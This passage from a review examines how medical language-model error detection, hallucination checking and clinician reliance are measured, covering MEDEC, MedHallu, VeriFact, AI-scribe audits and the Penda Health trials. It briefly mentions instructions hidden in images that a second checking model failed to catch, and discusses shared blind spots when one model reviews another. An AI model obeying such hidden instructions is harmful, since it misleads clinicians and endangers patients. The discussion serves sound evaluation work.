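Models with similar accuracy can make very different mistakes. The published rates imply that Claude found 63% of the errors and wrongly flagged 22% of the correct texts. o1-preview found 95% of the errors but wrongly flagged 62% of the correct texts.

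The correction score mostly measures similarity to a reference sentence. Doctor 1 scored 0.45, partly because their corrections were longer. In one case the reference named "Bruton agammaglobulinemia" and several models wrote "X-linked agammaglobulinemia", another name for the same disease. *MedGuards* (2026) proposes a score that also accounts for factual consistency and medical terminology.

Some of the planted errors are debatable. In one text, a tired 50-year-old woman with heartburn and a low blood count completed a test for hidden blood in her stool. According to the answer key, the text should have stated that she was referred for an endoscopy. Doctor 1 objected instead to a missing follow-up after an old biopsy, and Doctor 2 found no error. Endoscopy may be the best answer on an exam, but a note that records a different test can still be accurate.

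Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that o1-preview did better on the exam-based texts (73%) than on the private hospital notes (58%) because its training data included similar public texts. But Claude did worse on the exam-based texts (68%) than on the hospital notes (75%), so exposure to similar texts is at most part of the explanation.

Those models date from 2024. In August 2026, *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* tested 15 models on four datasets in three languages. It argues that the usual scores are misleading because these datasets contain pairs of notes that differ by one sentence. A model that tends to flag any mention of a particular drug may flag both notes in a pair and still be scored as correct on the faulty one. The paper therefore uses a Both-Correct Rate, the share of pairs in which the model flags the faulty note and clears the sound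 one. A program that flags everything has an accuracy of 50% on such pairs and a Both-Correct Rate of 0. If all of MEDEC's test texts had been paired, o1-preview's rate could not have exceeded about 38%, the share of correct texts that it cleared. The paper concludes that models find the relevant evidence but cannot judge whether the note's reasoning is sound.

*MedErrBench* (2026) criticizes most research on this task for relying on MEDEC, which is only in English and covers few types of error. MedErrBench's texts are in English, Chinese and Arabic. *MEDIC* (2024) points out another limitation, the rule of one error per note. A real note can have several, and a reviewer who expects only one error might stop looking after finding it.

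### False answers that fooled other models

In other tests, a model must judge whether an answer to a medical question is true. For *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen model wrote false answers to 10,000 questions based on research abstracts. It was given the abstract and the true answer, and had to write something similar but wrong. Three other models then compared each false answer with the true one. Pandit and colleagues generally kept a false answer only if at least one of the three preferred it, and called it "hard" if all three did.

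The tested models judged answers with and without the relevant source text. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a model misses false answers or flags correct ones.

| Model | All items, no source | Hard items, no source | All items, with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.625 | 0.877 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.483 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.446 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.606 | 0.556 | 0.676 |
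| Gemma-2-9B | 0.515 | 0.347 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 0.416 | 0.264 | 0.797 |

If half of the answers were false, a program that called every answer false would have an F1 of 0.667. Without the source, only one of 14 models, GPT-4o, scored higher.

Pandit and colleagues infer from the relatively good score of the small Qwen2.5-3B that size does not determine how well a model detects hallucinations. The way they chose the false answers is a more likely explanation. They used GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2-9B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as judges, and all three had already misjudged every hard item. Qwen2.5-3B was not a judge, so the hard items were not selected for its errors. Its precision of 0.495 also suggests that it flagged true and false answers almost indiscriminately.

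Letting GPT-4o reply "not sure" raised its F1 from 0.737 to 0.795, but it then gave a verdict on only 34% of the answers, so someone would still have to check the rest.

Incomplete answers were the hardest to detect. A Qwen model caught 54% of them, compared with 77% of answers that invented evidence. One of the paper's examples is "Penicillin kills bacteria", in reply to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. That statement is true, so a model checking for false statements would not flag it.

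### Checking each claim against the record

In MedHallu, access to the source helped almost all models. For a note about a patient, the natural source is the patient's own record. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every claim in a text against that record. The knowledge-graph check that caught poisoned output compares claims with general medical facts, so it could not detect a summary that gives a patient the wrong history.

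One of their examples is a model-written discharge summary for a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. It says, among other things, that he came in with vomiting, that he has the lung disease COPD, and that doctors put him on a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse. VeriFact checks it as follows:

1. **Split.** A language model rewrites the summary as simple statements, such as "The patient has a history of COPD." This summary produces 30.
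2. **Retrieve.** The software has already split the man's earlier notes into facts in the same way. For each claim, it looks up the most relevant ones, up to 50, with their dates and authors.
3. **Judge.** The language model compares the claim with those facts. A physician's note mentions COPD, so that claim is supported. Nurses recorded that the breathing tube was for a procedure, so the claim about septic shock is not supported. None of the retrieved facts mentions vomiting, so the record does not address that claim.
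4. **Report.** The system lists 27 claims as supported, two as not supported and one as not addressed, with a reason for each.

A doctor could then look up three claims instead of 30. The vomiting may be real, since the patient could have told somebody who didn't write it down.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, with three clinicians labelling each statement. Doctors wrote half of the summaries and Llama 3.1 70B, the same model that VeriFact used as its judge, wrote the other half. On the model-written summaries, VeriFact's best versions agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. Chung and colleagues say this suggests that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician.

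That comparison favours VeriFact, because a consensus is less erratic than a single colleague. Suppose two clinicians each choose the right one of two labels 92% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.85

That is about how often the clinicians agreed on sentences, so each of them may have matched the truth about as often as VeriFact did. By the same calculation, a clinician would match the truth on about 94% of single claims, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact.

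High agreement is also easier to reach when most claims are true. A checker that approved all 30 claims about the man with the infected bile duct would agree with VeriFact on 27 of them. The clinicians were least consistent about unsupported claims. When at least one of them marked a claim in a model-written summary as not supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time, about the one-in-three rate that results when two clinicians agree and the third does not.

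The number of facts retrieved mattered most. In one configuration, a chance-corrected measure of agreement rose from 0.50 with five facts to 0.90 with 50, probably because a true claim looks unsupported if the software misses the line that supports it. Splitting a summary into claims can also create errors. One summary listed several tests and then several diseases they had ruled out, and the model turned this into a claim that a heart scan had shown no infection around the eyes. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) found in *FactEHR* that models vary widely at this step, and that Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini.

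VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true. If a doctor once recorded the wrong allergy and others copied it, the system will mark the error as supported. VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, with about 79% agreement on whether a claim was supported, because the doctors knew things that the available notes did not contain.

The team has since tested more judges. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), a dataset released in August 2026, includes verdicts from Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek models. The best agreement is now 93.2%, according to *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

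### Omissions

Claim checking examines only the claims in the summary, so it can't detect facts that the summary leaves out. If the summary had omitted that the man with the infected bile duct needed a repeat procedure in four weeks, there would have been no claim to check and no warning. A summary that gave only his age would score 100%, and deleting the three doubtful claims would raise this summary's score from 90% to 100%.

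The check can run in the other direction, from the source to the text. Liu and Kolachalama (2026), in *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks*, extract the medical terms from a case and calculate the share that appear in a model's answer:

coverage = terms from the case that appear in the answer / terms in the case

In one case, a very short-sighted man suddenly loses sight in one eye two years after cataract surgery. An answer that correctly diagnosed a detached retina had a coverage of 0.875, missing only the term "emergency room". Some wrong answers ignored the two-year gap and attributed the vision loss to an infection from the operation. The formula gives "emergency room" and "two years" equal weight, although only the second affects the diagnosis. It also does not detect invented information, and Liu and Kolachalama tested it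 only on answers from Qwen 2.5 models.

Doctors can judge which missing facts matter, but it takes them a long time. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to compare 450 notes written by GPT-4 with the consultation transcripts (*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, 2025). Two doctors reviewed each sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

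| | Invented content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that inventions were more likely than omissions to be major errors. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one, so a checker that caught every invention but no omissions would have left most of the major errors in place.

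The team produced the 450 notes in 18 rounds of the same experiment, changing the prompt and the procedure along the way. One of the best versions made two major fabrications and no major omissions in 25 notes. The team reused the same 25 consultations in almost every round, so that version might do worse on new ones. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and their baseline prompts came from its product.

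A low hallucination rate per sentence can also mean that many notes contain a hallucination. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.47% would put at least one hallucination in about 35% of notes if hallucinations were spread at random. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, found published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in what researchers count probably explain some of this range.

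### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a note from a conversation. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that survived a strict review. Typical errors involved allergies, medicines or an invented patient identity. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination. In one call, the clinician said an examination was impossible, but the note still described the rash.

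MEDEC's errors are wrong diagnoses, treatments, next steps and microbes, which a reader can often spot because they conflict with the rest of the note. An invented examination, however, usually fits the rest of the note, so a reader can detect it only by checking the transcript or recording. A good score on MEDEC is therefore weak evidence that a model would catch an invented examination. Claim checking would be more useful for this, provided that the evidence includes the conversation.

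MedHallu's mix of errors also clearly differs from that in real notes. Only 0.5% of its false answers invent research evidence, while 76% misread the question. In GPT-4's notes, 43% of the hallucinations were fabrications and 30% contradicted something from the consultation, such as a plan the doctor had discussed. The comparison is inexact because the two studies define fabrication differently and MedHallu concerns research questions. MedHallu's false answers also had to fool other models, so they are probably harder to detect than most natural errors.

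### When most notes are sound

About half of MEDEC's test texts contain an error. Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 notes with errors in 5% of them, and a detector with 80% sensitivity (the share of faulty notes it flags) and 90% specificity (the share of sound notes it clears). It flags 40 of the 50 faulty notes and misses 10. It also flags 10% of the 950 sound notes, which is 95. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or 30%, are right. In general, if b is the share of notes with errors:

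share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

If half of the notes contained errors, 89% of the same detector's flags would be correct, so its warnings would look far more trustworthy even though the detector had not improved.

The table applies the rates that two models achieved on MEDEC to a hospital with errors in 5% of its notes:

| | Faulty notes flagged, of 50 | Sound notes flagged, of 950 | Flags that are right |
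|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 207 | 13% |
| o1-preview | 48 | 587 | 8% |

The detector in the example could still save work, since a doctor who read its 135 flagged notes would find 80% of the faulty ones. With o1-preview, the doctor would have to read 635 notes, almost two thirds of the total. The 5% error rate is only an illustration. If 31% of notes contained errors, as in the study of AI scribes, 78% of the example detector's flags would be correct.

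### Review by a second model

A hospital might have one model write a note and another check it. If the writer makes errors in 50 of 1,000 notes and the checker misses 20% of them, 10 remain. But suppose 20 of the 50 come from a misconception that both models learned in training. The checker will miss all 20 of those and 6 of the other 30, leaving 26.

MedHallu gives some evidence of such shared mistakes, even among models from different companies. Slightly more than a third of its false answers are "hard", meaning that they fooled all three judges. If each judge had independently been fooled half of the time, only one in seven of the answers that fooled at least one judge would have fooled all three. Judges that were fooled more often could explain the larger share, but then few answers would have fooled just one judge, and the three levels of difficulty are about equally common. The estimate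 is rough because Pandit and colleagues also put some answers that fooled no judge in the "easy" group.

A checker needs less medical knowledge when it can compare the text with evidence. In MedHallu, giving the general models the source text raised their average F1, excluding GPT-4o, from 0.533 to 0.784. VeriFact also worked fairly well, although the same Llama model wrote the summaries and judged them. By contrast, a second copy of the model mostly failed to protect against the instructions hidden in Clusmann and colleagues' images, perhaps because it was vulnerable to them too.

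Fox and colleagues measured how much the choice of checking model affects the results. Claude Opus 5 found 5,898 possible errors in the scribes' notes that seemed important. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every one, with a third model breaking ties, and only 618 remained. Claude rejected more candidates than GPT-5.5 did, even though it had proposed them. In a sample of the notes, Claude alone would have found errors in 27.8% of notes and GPT-5.5 alone in 54.8%. Adding GPT-5.5 and the tiebreaker to Claude's verdicts changed the result by only one percentage point.

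The instructions made a much larger difference. When Fox and colleagues told the same model to be lenient instead of strict, the share of candidates it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A seller could therefore rewrite one prompt to make a scribe look much safer or a checker appear to catch many more errors.

Two clinicians checked the strict version's results without knowing its verdicts. They upheld 32 of the 33 flagged errors they reviewed, but they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in the same samples to be real errors. Those 13 came from candidates that the reviewing models had rated important, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the 5,280 rejected candidates were real errors.

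## Studies of how clinicians and patients respond

Researchers show people a model's answers, some of them wrong, and vary the accompanying hedges, confidence scores and warnings to see whether these change what people do.

### What readers infer from an answer

Chatbots rarely display a confidence score, so readers must judge an answer by its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. This non-medical study used trivia and exam questions from many subjects, with explanations written by three models that are now old. Participants read each explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

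The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a short statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

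Readers were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues had varied this wording independently of the model's real confidence, so they selected the responses where the two matched. In that subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

But the readers' own answers did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. A doctor who can order a test might gain more from the same warning.

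Readers may also take an answer without any hedge as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the text expressed certainty. They also found that the human ratings developers use in post-training are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Training on such ratings would discourage models from hedging, even though readers respond to hedges.

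### "I'm not sure, but" on medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how people respond to hedged AI answers. Each of 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). All participants could search the web.

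| Group | Agreed with the system's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| System, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| System, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| System, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No system | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Participants' comments suggest a reason for the difference. They more often attributed impersonal hedges to a hard question or conflicting information, and first-person hedges to the system's own limits.

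People without the system did at least as well as any other group. About 93% of them searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. People therefore seem to have used the system in place of a web search. Searching would probably have served them better, but only because the system was wrong half the time.

The high error rate also favoured the hedges. Kim and colleagues assigned them at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. In the first-person group, participants' accuracy was 8.4 points higher on hedged answers when the system was wrong, but 3.0 points lower when it was right. If those differences held elsewhere, random hedging would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 74% of the time:

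8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0) ≈ 0.74

The two differences come from an exploratory analysis and are imprecise, so the threshold is only a rough guide. But many current models exceed that accuracy on written medical questions, so their hedges would need to fall mainly on wrong answers. Hedging also reduced willingness to use the system, which was 2.91 on a five-point scale in the first-person group and 3.25 in the group without hedges.

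### Scores and highlighted words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared ways of displaying uncertainty. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on words with a low token probability.

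None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without a display, 65% with highlighted words, 65% with scored steps and 62% with a single score. The differences were not significant. Highlighting raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Scored steps left agreement unchanged, but participants checked less, opening the linked sources for 32% of questions instead of 56% and searching the web for 25% instead of 34%.

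Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scored steps to judge reliability without looking elsewhere, which would be sensible if the scores were accurate. The team chose not to select answers with accurate scores because it wanted to reproduce what current methods show users. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish the effects of a poor display from those of inaccurate scores.

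Rezaeian and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed AI confidence scores to 28 health professionals assessing breast cancer cases. High scores increased trust but led to overreliance, which lowered diagnostic accuracy. Low scores made the professionals agree with the AI less and take longer. The study was not randomised, so other changes between its stages may have contributed to these effects.

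In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed outlines that an image-analysis program, not a language model, had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see the program's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These figures don't show whether the physicians trusted the right outlines or whether they missed more mistakes when they reviewed faster.

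### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Both groups could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, which were error-free for one group and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other.

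| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the share of correct top diagnoses fell by about 37 percentage points on the three cases with errors. Only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some physicians never saw the errors.

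The trial had no group without a model, so it does not show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. If correct advice helped, that alone would produce a gap between the two groups. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students, included a comparison group that received no explanation. Misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence did not reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

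Medical expertise seems to give people some protection against models' bad advice. Columbia DBMI's account of a study there, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports that models' explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the model gave a convincing rationale for bad advice.

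Experience gives clinicians only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

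### Advice with citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer written questions twice, before and after seeing a model's answer. The model, CORA, looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the questions, since the study had no comparison group that did so without the model's advice.

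The physicians also judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they judged that at least one did.

Convincing citations may not have caused all of these reversals, because physicians who were already wavering could have rated the sources more generously. Trusting supportive citations was also reasonable on average, since by majority rating CORA was right on 93% of questions with a supportive citation and 66% of those without one.

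Physicians made more errors by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. They gave up a right answer in 17 cases where CORA was wrong, but in 61 cases where CORA was right, they started with a wrong answer and either kept it or switched to another wrong one. The reported counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians were with its help. This gap may be smaller on new patients, because the questions came from public benchmarks that could have been in the training data of the underlying model, Llama 4 Scout.

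An earlier trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), also found that physicians who could use GPT-4 did not score significantly higher than those who had only the usual reference sources, even though GPT-4 did well alone.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

The largest of these trials tested people with no clinician to help them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions they considered relevant and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. One group consulted GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

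Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversations | Right action chosen, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

After these conversations, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action, and about 43% of all choices were right.

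Missing information explains part of the loss. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the participant left necessary details out of the opening message, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some participants also narrowed the conversation by asking questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

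A larger loss, of at least 34 points, came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so their lists were hardly more accurate than the models' suggestions. This was only partly misreading, because the answers did not make clear enough which possibility mattered most, and people without medical training could not work it out.

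The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong conditions carried no penalty, so a model that listed many conditions would have had an advantage over a person who listed one.

Other failures came from the models' answers rather than from how people read them. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

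Tests without people did not predict these results. When another model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations, and its scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real participants. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, though in Handler and colleagues' more recent tests, models still seldom asked for missing details when a message sounded harmless.

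### How a well-calibrated score can fail

Model B, the earlier example of perfect calibration, gives 54% confidence to 200 answers, of which 92 are wrong, and 99% confidence to another 800, of which 8 are wrong. If a doctor checks all 200 doubtful answers and recognises every error among them, only 8 errors remain. If the doctor dismisses a random half of the low-confidence warnings, about 54 errors remain, even though the confidence scores are just as accurate.

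Clinicians sometimes ignore correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), examiners disregarded correct indications from an image-analysis system in nearly 16% of cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found reports of clinicians dismissing alerts, and of trust collapsing after an error even when the system's performance stayed within expected limits. A doctor who sees a model make one confident error may likewise stop trusting its confidence scores, even if such errors are as rare as the scores imply.

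The harm from over-trust depends on which patients the errors affect. A doctor who stops checking Model B's 99% answers will miss at most 8 errors, which seems acceptable for the time saved. But if most of those errors affect patients with a gastric bypass, as in the earlier example, not checking becomes dangerous in a clinic that treats many such patients.

People can also tire of warnings. Of Model B's 200 doubtful answers, 108 are right, so more than half of the doctor's checks would find no error, and each run of false alarms would seem to justify dismissing the next warning. These experiments are too short to measure this fatigue, since Kim and colleagues' participants answered only eight questions and Qazi and colleagues' physicians saw six cases. Alerts in routine care are a better source of evidence.

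### What short written cases leave out

The error rates in these experiments are mostly artificial. Models were wrong on half of the questions in both studies of laypeople's responses to uncertainty, and on half of the cases in one arm of Qazi and colleagues' trial. A doctor whose system is wrong once in 50 cases might be less watchful because errors are rare, or might have learned over months which kinds of answer to doubt. A single session can't show either effect, or whether a colleague, a pharmacist or a follow-up visit would catch the mistake.

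Bean and colleagues note that their participants were reading about symptoms such as chest pain, not having them, and felt none of the urgency or stress of a real illness. That urgency or stress could make patients more careful or less able to describe what they feel.

Some newer studies come closer to practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a system that made suggestions during a simulated consultation, while physicians were still gathering information. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) examined whether physicians copied the chatbot's assessments in a trial with real patients. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and the two groups' notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses,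 tests or treatment plans.

The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct copying. It makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a physician who followed one bad suggestion in 100 consultations would hardly change the notes as a group. Similar notes could also mean physicians paid little attention to the chatbot, including when it was right.

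## Evidence from systems in use

Studies in working clinics can show what happens to patients after a visit, which experiments with written cases cannot. The most informative ones come from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and a supervised internship.

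### Graded alerts in Nairobi

Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' decisions. Whenever a clinician finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the history, diagnosis or medicines, software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model takes under three seconds on average to return a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave the plan unchanged.

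*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics between January 30 and April 18, 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. It ran unseen for the rest, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have received. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

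A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The March and April error rates below are calculated from the paper's figures for relative reductions and the number of visits per avoided error.

| | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
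| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% |

The absolute rates are uncertain because physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more than expected by chance (κ between 0.22 and 0.29).

The colours gave clinicians useful information about treatment. Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the last treatment alert was green, 54% where it was yellow and 68% where it was red. For tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

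### Training clinicians to use the alerts

At first, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians who could not see the alerts. In March, Penda began coaching clinicians by discussing real examples and showing each of them how their share of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

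The tool reduced treatment errors by 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and by 12.7% after the coaching began. Clinicians also seemed to learn from it, since the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%. But Penda did not randomise the coaching, and during the first month it also fixed slow software that had delayed the alerts, so the coaching may explain only part of the improvement.

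The improvement took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

### Patient outcomes

Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' later behaviour is also a poor measure of quality. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

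Staff filed 12 safety reports, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to the tool. The tool had raised several red alerts, but nobody could see them. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had access. The tool had recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not appear reliably at that stage, and Penda does not know whether the clinician saw them. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in three cases it failed to suggest a safer alternative.

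A larger trial of patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. Research staff reached nearly all the patients by telephone.

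Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others, but the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more.

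The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures. Clinicians received no extra incentives to follow the alerts, and some in the comparison group may have kept habits they learned from the tool in the first study.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision to follow or reject it was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Most of the lost benefit thus seems to have come from how clinicians responded to the alerts.

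Following every alert would not be safe either. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of the system. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 cases, a risk in the clinician's first draft was entirely absent from the final notes.

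Penda's own review of 100 cases from the same version had found no harmful advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the two reviews must have used different standards or different kinds of cases.

### Better notes and better care

The clearest benefits of AI Consult in Nairobi were in physicians' ratings of clinicians' notes. AI Consult also led clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may come from recording more rather than treating patients better.

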